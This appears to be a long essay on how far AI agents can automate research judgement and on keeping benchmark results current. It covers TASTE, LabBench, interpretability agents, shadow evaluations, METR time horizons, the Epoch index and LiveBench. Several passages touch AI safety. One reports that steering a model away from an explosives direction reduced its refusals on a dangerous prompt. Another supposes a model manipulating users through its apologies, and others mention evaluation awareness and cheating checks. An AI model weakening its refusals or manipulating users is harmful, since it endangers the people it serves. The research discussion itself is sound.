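Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) built *TASTE* to test whether models can recognise a good question. They collected 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals where experienced researchers clearly preferred one. Baig et al. estimate that other researchers would agree with those preferences 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the margin of error with 92 pairs is about 10 points, so Fable 5 may have done hardly better than guessing.

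Andrew Hall, who had an agent extend the study of voting by mail, has since tested models' research questions and study designs separately. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) asked 19 models to propose studies of cause and effect in American politics. Graders compared each proposal with a condensed paper by the political economist Jim Snyder, without knowing which was which. They preferred GPT-4's designs to Snyder's only 9% of the time, but preferred the designs of almost every leading model released since January 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra's win rate was 93%, according to a Chinese news report, *测试揭示 AI 科研能力分化* (杨, 2026). Only Claude Fable 5.1 clearly beat Snyder on the value of the question. However, the human graders did not consistently agree on which questions were better, so those scores may reflect the graders as much as the models.

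Defining a construct and building a test for it is the step closest to writing a package. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), the AI evaluation nonprofit METR asked models to design new evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

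Models do much better at designing experiments once someone has chosen the problem. In Sherburn's *TasteVal* (2026), a model plans experiments on one of eight AI research problems, and the same separate coding agent carries them out for every model. A model that reaches an expert's score with half the computing time gets a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 got 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37) against the best human attempt at each problem, at about a thirtieth of the cost.

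Results were less favourable in laboratory biology. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave agents the records a laboratory had at each of 20 decision points and asked what to do next. The best agents met about 41% of the grading criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed they had the necessary knowledge. TasteVal scores progress on the problem, whereas LabBench compares the agent's choice with the laboratory's decision, which may not have been the only good one.

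Running the experiment is the most automated step, but it is not yet fully automated. OpenAI reports that agents complete 46% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering*.

### Explaining what a component does

A circuit search returns a list of components, and someone then has to work out what each one does. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay and colleagues tested whether an agent could do this for six published circuits. The largest has 64 attention heads and comes from a Llama model that tracks which object is in which box.

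Their agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, received 20 prompts from the task and analysed one component at a time:

1. It read the results of the previous experiments.
2. It wrote three to five hypotheses about the component's role.
3. It chose new experiments to separate them, such as activation patching on prompts it had written itself.
4. It repeated these steps until it was ready to give a final description.

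Claude then grouped components with similar descriptions, and GPT-5 matched each description to one from the original paper. The agent looked competitive with the human experts, although its match was usually imperfect. But a much simpler system, in which Claude received a fixed batch of results and wrote its description in a single pass with no chance to test anything, did about as well.

Claude could give some of the answers from prior knowledge, which is one reason to distrust both scores. When Haklay and colleagues asked it about the indirect object circuit without giving it any results, it listed the heads by layer and number and described their roles. This prior knowledge wasn't obvious from the agent's work, because the agent never mentioned recognising the task, mostly avoided the published terms, and still made mistakes. For the box task, Claude could guess an algorithm close to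 the published one.

To separate memory from reasoning, the researchers replaced each experimental result with a mixture,

(1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result,

and raised α from 0 to 1. Accuracy on the indirect object circuit barely changed up to α = 0.7 and then dropped sharply. Memory alone therefore can't explain the scores, since a system relying only on memory would have done just as well with pure noise. The flat stretch is harder to interpret, because either memory filled the gaps or the real pattern was still visible through the noise.

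The human answers were also doubtful. Tigges and colleagues, who tracked circuits through training, had labelled one head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token" head. The agent's experiments did not consistently show that pattern, so Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 examples of ordinary text. The previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them. That is probably far more often than chance, so the label has some basis, but nobody had specified how often a head must show a pattern to be labelled with it. An agent could therefore have lost marks for describing this head more accurately than Tigges and colleagues did.

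Comparing final answers also gives the agent no credit for good method. In one experiment, the agent replaced the people in the prompt with a company and a client to test whether a head's role extended beyond personal names. The single-pass system could not have run that test, but the test did not affect the agent's score.

### A test that needs no published answer

Haklay and colleagues therefore tried a test that doesn't use human explanations at all. If two heads do the same job, giving one head the other's weights should hardly change the model's predictions. The researchers separately swapped the weights that determine where a head attends and those that determine what it passes on. After each swap, they measured the change in the next-token probabilities with the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is zero when two distributions are identical. The distance between two heads is

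½ × (√JSD after swapping where they attend + √JSD after swapping what they pass on),

measured on 40 prompts. Good groups should contain heads that are close to each other and far from the rest. For each head, let a be its average distance to the others in its group and b its average distance to the nearest other group. Its silhouette score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b).

A head with a = 0.20 and b = 0.25 scores 0.2. A negative score means the head is closer to another group than to its own. The table gives average scores for the five circuits the researchers tested this way.

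| Circuit | Random groups | Experts' groups | Agent's groups | Single-pass groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Indirect object, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

On all five circuits, the experts' groups scored at least as well as either system's average. The agent beat the single-pass system on only two. Results varied a lot between runs, though, and the agent's best grouping for acronyms scored 0.30, above the experts' 0.16.

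This kind of test suits reruns because it works on a new model whose circuit nobody has described, so an agent can't rely on remembering a published answer. But it checks the groups, not the explanations, so an agent that correctly grouped the name movers and then described them as punctuation detectors would get the same score as one that described them correctly.

### An agent that tests its own explanations

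Researchers have been trying to automate this step for several years. In 2023, a team at MIT built artificial functions whose behavior was already known, then asked AI agents to experiment on them and describe what they did. The agents failed to describe almost half of the functions accurately, according to MIT CSAIL's *AI agents help explain other AI systems*.

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a more recent system that both finds and explains sparse autoencoder features. To test an explanation, the agent writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not, and runs them all through the model. It scores the explanation on seven measures, such as whether a language model can use it to predict which texts activate the feature. Then the agent revises the explanation where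 it scored worst.

One feature started with the label "Knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting". In revising it, the agent found that the feature responds to informal French, which the label did not mention. For another feature, explanations about computer code and about medical research scored similarly, so the agent reported that the feature had no single meaning.

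The headline result is less convincing than these examples. A revised label ranked first for 79% of features when Gemini 2.5 Pro did the revising, 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet and 64% with GPT-4o mini. But each original label was ranked against up to four revisions, and if all five were equally good, a revision would come first 80% of the time. The Gemini and Claude figures are therefore about what chance would produce, and with GPT-4o mini the original label did better than chance. As in Haklay and colleagues' study, the scores don't clearly show that experimenting improved on a single pass.

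The system's findings are better evidence. In a different kind of model, it picked out neurons that another team had identified by hand. It also found a direction in Gemma 2's activations related to explosives, and pushing the model away from that direction reduced refusals on one dangerous prompt without affecting harmless requests or an unrelated refusal. So agents can already do parts of this step, but someone still needs to check a package's explanation.

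*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes an experiment in which 936 agents wrote 936 studies over twelve weeks. Of the 552 abstracts that reported a null result, 68% treated it as proof that there was no effect. In a rerun, an agent making this mistake would report that a finding no longer holds when there was too little data to tell. A package can prevent this by fixing the smallest effect that matters and returning "fails" only when the confidence interval rules out an effect of that size.

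### Handing over the whole study

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested how agents handle the later decisions in a study, such as when to abandon an idea. They gave an agent the central question from each of two unpublished papers, then asked researchers who wrote those papers to grade the result as they would a conference submission. In this setup, which they call a shadow evaluation, the agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

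The two questions were how to control a language model's persona and how to detect when the data reaching a model for tables no longer resembles the data it was built on. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, 3,000 dollars of API credit and access to GPUs. The authors rated the persona paper 2 out of 6 and the other paper 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents handled the engineering well. They repaired broken GPU environments, ran hundreds of experiments and found the relevant literature, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own. The researchers identified five recurring failures:

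- **Judging the standard.** The agents rejected promising ideas after testing them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets.
- **Responding to criticism.** They added caveats instead of redesigning the experiment.
- **Backtracking.** One agent rejected six approaches in its first fourteen hours and never fundamentally changed course in the 110 that remained before the original deadline.
- **Managing resources.** Both agents left more than half of their API credit unspent.
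- **Following instructions.** Both papers exceeded the page limit, and the persona agent ended its planned 42 hours of exploration after five.

An AI reviewer had rejected every draft and raised many of the same objections as the human graders, so the agents had useful criticism but used it badly. The reviewer still may not have been a good judge. Both papers deserved rejection, and there was no good paper as a positive control to test whether the reviewer would accept one.

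The researchers repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex to check that the agent software had not caused the problems. That agent used a more realistic dataset but spent all its credit in just over two days, and its paper had most of the same weaknesses. Some outside experts still think that tighter controls around the model would have solved part of the problem, according to Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a report in *Nature*.

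Two questions are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. The agents had to submit a paper, so they could not report that they had made no progress. Kapoor and Narayanan, who examined the GPT-4 primality test, are on the core team. They acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon automate its own development. They recruited collaborators with other views and recorded their predictions beforehand. The collaborators' median estimate of the chance of acceptance was 30%, but 9 of the 11 who answered another question expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix, which did not happen.

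Newer models have since replaced the ones in the study. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan say they plan to run shadow evaluations regularly. Each round needs new unpublished papers and willing authors, because a question no longer gives a fair test once its answer is public. The persona paper is now public, so that test can't be rerun cleanly on a newer model. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) also lists several tests of research agents that were run once, on models from 2024 and 2025, and found no later results for these tests.

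A later benchmark, *Into the Unknown* (2026), uses 15 open problems. Each comes with a published paper, its code and data, and a direction for further work suggested by one of its authors. The agent writes a follow-up paper, which is graded on one rubric for that direction and another for research integrity. Because the direction is supplied, the benchmark doesn't test whether agents can choose one.

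Maier reports a comparison between agent studies and human papers on continual learning, which studies how models can keep learning without losing earlier skills. Only 20% of the 125 agent studies introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem, compared with 90% of the 166 human papers. The real gap is probably smaller, because the human papers had all been accepted at major conferences, which select for novelty.

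### A lasting barrier or a step not yet automated

These results could mean that research judgement will stay with people. Developers improve models most easily where a program can check the answer, but no program can check whether a question is worth asking, and people provide only a weak training signal. Hall and Myers suggest that the value of a research question may depend partly on a person having chosen it. If so, a model could not catch up by getting better at choosing questions.

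They could also mean only that nobody has automated this step yet. Experimental design looked like a human strength when GPT-4 was winning 9% of comparisons with Snyder. Sherburn found that the compute multiplier of leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, although their final scores showed no such acceleration. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had models compete to train a small language model in fewer steps, and found that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 did much better than the rest. The models differed in how they chose experiments and read noisy results, but none invented a fundamentally new method.

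For design and interpretation, the second reading is more convincing. Later experiments can reveal bad choices, which gives developers something to train on, and LabBench's hints suggest that models often already have the relevant knowledge. For choosing questions, the evidence is too weak to favour either reading. When experts disagree about which question is better, nobody can show that a model chooses better than they do, so people may keep this step for lack of a good way to measure it.

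### Judgement once, or at every rerun

Some findings need a person's judgement only while someone is writing the package. For the induction-head test, for example, a person had to choose the random tokens, the threshold and the rule about copying, but on the next ordinary transformer the program only has to calculate an average. Those choices work only as long as their assumptions hold, and researchers had to decide again what counted as induction when they studied Mamba.

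Other findings need human judgement at every rerun. Suppose a package tests whether a model's apologies manipulate users. The scoring guide, written from older models' replies, might list flattery and attempts to make the user feel guilty. A new model might instead say, just as the user is about to leave, how much it has enjoyed the conversation. Whether that is manipulative depends on the context, and the guide has no rule for it.

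Most packages contain some of each. For each step, the table shows what the author can decide in advance and what should prompt a person to get involved again.

| Step | What the author can settle | What calls for a new judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | The claim to test | The claim no longer affects any decision |
| Defining the construct | Which behaviour counts | A new model shows a form that the definition does not cover |
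| Designing controls | Known cases that should pass or fail | Signs of training on the test, or of evaluation awareness |
| Running | The procedure and its checks | A new architecture needs a different measurement |
| Interpreting | The decision rule | A result near the threshold, or a skill with no detectable mechanism |
| Deciding what matters | The smallest change worth reporting | People start using the model for something with different risks |

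An author who isn't sure which kind of finding they have can test it by having two experts label 100 of the new model's replies, without seeing each other's labels or the program's. Suppose the experts agree with each other on 90% of the replies, and the program's labels used to match theirs on 88%. If the match rate is now 70%, the drop is about three times its standard error, and a person needs to revisit the rule. If the rate is still 87%, the author can leave the rule alone until the next model. At three minutes per reply and 65 dollars an hour, the two experts would cost 650 dollars, about a third of what the earlier cost model allows for human checking.

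## Publishing results that are updated with each new model

A conventional paper has no place for the next rerun. Its text is fixed on the day it comes out, and a result from a later model goes into a different paper, which readers of the original may never see. A publication built around a packaged experiment would need four parts:

- a claim with a version number;
- a runnable package with its own version number, archived so that old versions still work;
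- a table of outcomes, with the date, the model, both version numbers and the raw score in each row;
- a rule for withdrawing the claim, written before the results it will be applied to.

In the induction-head test, for example, version 1 of the claim might be that every transformer language model contains an induction head. The one-layer transformer fails, so the maintainers publish version 2, which covers only transformers with two or more layers. The old rows stay in the table, marked with the version of the claim that was tested. If the maintainers later change the threshold, they can apply the new one to the stored scores. If they change the inputs, they have to run the old models again, which they can't do once a company has withdrawn them.

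Raw scores also show changes that verdicts miss. Models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful, so a column of verdicts would show no change. But Newsroom America also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar".

The withdrawal rule has to distinguish between three reasons for withdrawing a claim: the claim is false of new models, the test can no longer measure it, or nobody needs the answer any more. Only the first is evidence against the claim.

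### Living reviews in medicine

Medicine has had a similar practice, the living systematic review, for about a decade. A systematic review collects the studies on one question, such as whether a drug prevents strokes, and often pools their results into one estimate. In a living review, the reviewers keep searching, often every month, and add new evidence as it appears. Elliott, Synnot and colleagues (2017), in *Living systematic review*, give three conditions for starting one: the question matters for decisions, the existing evidence leaves important uncertainty, and new studies are likely.

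The reviewers decide in advance how often to search and what will trigger an update. If a search finds nothing, they change only the date of the last search. They promptly add studies that could affect the conclusion and can delay adding small ones that could not. When one of the three conditions no longer holds, they stop the regular updates. Cochrane, the largest publisher of such reviews, gives a substantially changed version its own identifier and keeps the earlier versions available.

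These rules would suit packaged experiments, but pooling results would not. Each new trial of a drug adds evidence about the same effect, so pooling trials makes the estimate more precise and may eventually settle the question. A new language model is a new subject, so results from earlier models can't settle the question for it.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, so no single test can follow progress for long. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI, therefore joins many of them into one scale. Its index drew on 41 benchmarks when it published Epoch AI's *Overview*. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

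expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply the benchmark separates models near that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch estimates all three quantities together from the table of scores.

Models that take both an old test and a new one link the two. Suppose α is 0.1 for both tests. Model B scores 88% on the old test, which puts it 20 points above that test's difficulty, and 27% on the new one, which puts it 10 points below. The new test is therefore 30 points harder. If model A scores 50% on the old test and model C scores 50% on the new one, C is 30 points more capable than A, even though they never took the same test.

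The calculation assumes that both tests measure the same ability in every model, so construct drift in an old benchmark can distort the link. The link is also weak when the old test is nearly saturated. With the same α, an increase from 98% to 99% corresponds to 7 points, while an increase from 50% to 51% corresponds to 0.4.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and re-estimates every other model relative to them whenever the data change. A model's score can therefore change even if nobody has tested it again. Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that the two fixed values may also be revisited. The record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 that Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* is specific to the November 2026 edition of the index. Gringras and Salahshoor's finding that published papers lag the best model by 10.45 points also depends on the edition,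 so it could change even if the papers did not.

Epoch has also changed its method, moving to a Bayesian model that gives each index value a range of plausible values, as Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*. That model can't handle a score of exactly 100%, so the program replaces it with 99.9%. In *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, Tim H (2026) soon objected to the influence of this choice. The formula suggests why it could matter. With α at 0.1, a score of 99.9% corresponds to a model 69 points above the test's difficulty, and 99% to one 46 points above. Index values would move far less than that, because the index combines many scores and allows for noise, but a dated record should still include the cut-off.

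### METR's time horizons

METR's series handles old values more transparently. It reports a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model should succeed half the time. For a task of length t, the fitted curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t))),

where h is the horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

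Within each version of the series, METR keeps the tasks and basic method the same and adds models. When it enlarged the set of tasks in January 2026, it started version 1.1. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* shows both this version and version 1.0, with a dated log of changes. Results for the same model can differ a lot between versions. The November 2023 release of GPT-4 had a horizon of about 9 minutes in version 1.0 and about 4 minutes in version 1.1. Someone who combined results from the two versions without noticing would misjudge the trend.

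In March 2026 METR found an error in its fitting code, which had penalised steep curves and so made every curve too flat. A strong model passes most of the available tasks, so little data constrains the point where its curve reaches 50%, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. It also tests other modelling choices, which had an even larger effect on the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, the leading model at the time.

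| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| As listed in February 2026 | about 14.5 hours |
| After the March correction | 12 hours |
| Corrected, with every task under 15 minutes counted as a success | 9 hours |
| Corrected, without the publicly available tasks | 7.2 hours |

The third row is strange because a model that did strictly better would get a lower score. Failures on a few very easy tasks flatten the curve and move its halfway point towards longer tasks, so removing those failures moves it back. The drop in the fourth row came mostly from a handful of machine learning tasks of a kind that Opus 4.6 is good at. Such a drop could also suggest training on public tasks, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.

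METR publishes its analysis code and raw data, so outsiders can also test these choices. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. A claim about the trend is therefore safer to maintain than a claim about one model's horizon.

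Some tenfold increases in time horizon are harder than others, so the trend also needs careful reading. Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for these systems. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

New models can also become too capable for the series to measure reliably. METR's *Progress Report December* (2026) described the enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated within weeks of its release. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, which serves the same purpose as reporting "does not apply". In November, Kinniment and colleagues added much longer and more open-ended tasks.

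### LiveBench and replaceable questions

LiveBench, which White, Dooley and colleagues introduced in 2024, updates its questions as well as the models it tests. It draws the questions from recent mathematics competitions, research papers, news articles and datasets, so that a model is less likely to have trained on them. The original plan was to refresh the whole set every six months, but updates soon became less regular. The broad categories stay the same, and every question still has an objectively correct answer that a program can check without a judge model.

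Each release has its own date, and users can still run earlier ones. Scores from different releases can't be compared directly, because new questions may be harder. Suppose a model scores 60 on the June questions and its successor scores 63 on the December ones. If the older model scores 55 on the December questions, the improvement is 8 points, not 3. People who run a leaderboard and replace its questions have to keep retesting old models or start a new series of scores.

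A packaged experiment can use this design only if its author can specify what makes a new question equivalent to an old one. This is easy for the random tokens in the induction test but hard for conversations about a user's delusions.

### How Papers with Code ended

Papers with Code began in 2018 as a free website that matched machine learning papers with their code. Users also recorded benchmark results in its thousands of public leaderboards. Facebook, now Meta, took it over in 2019. For years, many researchers used it to look up the best result on a task, and it hosted pages for several editions of the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge.

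Meta closed the site in July 2025. Hugging Face offered a page of trending papers as a successor, but at launch it did not continue the leaderboards. Links in papers and software no longer led to the tables they cited. Most of the data survived because the site had released regular exports under an open licence and volunteers kept copies.

After the closure, copies preserved the old results, but nobody was obliged to add new ones. A publication that is meant to be updated should therefore name a successor or a second host. It should also show the date of its last update, so that readers can tell whether updates have stopped.

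### Conferences, critiques and logbooks

Researchers have had little reason to do this upkeep. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* acknowledges that reproducibility studies do badly by machine learning's usual standard of novelty because they don't propose new architectures or beat records. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which Joelle Pineau started in 2018 as a community experiment, has become an official track at NeurIPS for the December 2026 conference in Sydney. It welcomes failed reproductions and studies that extend a finding to new model architectures, which includes reruns.

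The track still publishes finished papers. Each one must first pass review at the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), and it belongs to that journal, not to the NeurIPS proceedings. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* limits submissions to studies of papers published in 2025 or later, so a rerun of the 2022 induction-head claim would not qualify. Adding a sixth row to an existing table would also be too little for a paper. The call recommends archiving code with Software Heritage, which gives each version a permanent identifier, and a living publication could use the same service.

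Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) proposed a broader remedy in *Position: Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*. They point out that the big conferences can't attach a correction to a published paper or make its authors withdraw it. Critiques therefore end up in blog posts or less visible venues. One in the journal *Distill* has 2% as many citations as the paper it criticises. Their track would link each accepted critique to its target, like an erratum, and would accept criticism of results that reproduce but don't support the authors' conclusion.

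Such a track might attract petty or hostile submissions, and some refutations might be wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues cite a case where critics of a defence for image classifiers found errors in their own experiments and had to revise their claims. To address these risks, Schaeffer and colleagues would invite the original authors into the review and reject papers that only nitpick. For reruns, the link to the original claim matters most, because a failed rerun changes very little if nobody connects it to that claim.

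Public logbooks, like those from the ICML 2026 reproduction event, record attempts in more detail. The Hugging Face template has one page per claim and stores each command with its output and duration. A summary compares the cost and scope of the attempt with those of a full replication, and a downloadable bundle lets someone else continue the work. Unlike a journal, a logbook can include attempts that crashed. But each logbook is stored under its participant's account and covers one attempt at one paper, so someone still has to combine the attempts into a table.

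### Objections and replies

Readers who cite a page that changes may later find that it no longer supports their claim. They can avoid this by citing a version and a date, as people already do with software, provided the publisher keeps every version readable. METR's parallel series comes close to this. An index that re-estimates all its values needs dated snapshots, because otherwise the numbers people cited will no longer be available.

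The lack of credit for updates is harder to fix. METR needs at least one to two weeks for each model it evaluates, because staff have to set up the model, restart broken runs and check for cheating. *Joining Epoch AI and linkpost*, by the statistician who wrote METR's note on modelling assumptions, describes the note as the result of "a few months of work". Papers give credit to the person who starts a series, and the NeurIPS track gives credit for one careful study of it, but the person who adds the ninth model gets little from either. Listing the contributors to each version would help, but stable jobs would probably help more, and both Epoch and METR pay people to do this work.

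Maintainers may also update selectively. If a finding holds in 70% of models, and maintainers publish every success but only half the failures, the published success rate will be 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.15), or 82%. A lack of staff can also create gaps, without any intent to mislead. As of May 2026, METR's page had no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, and METR warned readers there not to treat the list as complete. A better safeguard than a warning is to announce in advance which models will be tested and by when, and to give every skipped model a row with the reason.

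Repeated testing causes false alarms even when everyone is honest. If a finding remains true of 20 models and each independent check has a 5% chance of wrongly reporting a failure, the chance of at least one false failure is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

The problem is milder in a living medical review, because each update reuses the earlier data. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated in 1969 that testing accumulating data 20 times gives a false positive about 25% of the time.

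A stricter threshold of 0.25% per check would bring the 64% down to about 5%, but the maintainers would have to know in advance that there will be 20 models. For an open-ended series, they could instead allow the kth model an error rate of 0.05 × 6/(π²k²). These rates never add up to more than 5%, however long the series runs. But the tenth model's rate is only 0.03%, so a real failure there could easily go unreported. A simpler method is to repeat the test with fresh inputs after a failure, and to record "fails" only if the second run fails too. Two independent errors coincide 0.25% of the time, which again gives about 5% over 20 models. Fresh inputs don't protect against a fault in the scoring code, so the controls have to pass as well.

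The last objection is that whoever provides funding or access can influence the published results. Google DeepMind funded the research behind Epoch's index, which ranks Google's models, although Epoch says that it holds full rights to the index. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, the agreement was unpaid, but Anthropic supplied most of the evidence and could review and edit the summary. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though METR could disclose this. Handing a tool to a neutral host, as Anthropic did with Petri, removes one conflict of interest, but the host still needs funding.

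Open code and data make a maintainer easier to check and to replace, as the outside analyses of METR's series show. But about 85% of METR's tasks are private, to keep models from training on them, and LiveBench has held back its newest questions for the same reason. Outsiders can recalculate METR's old horizons, but they can't measure the next model on the same tasks. This makes the series depend on one organisation, so the maintainers of a private test should agree in advance who will receive the questions if they stop running it.
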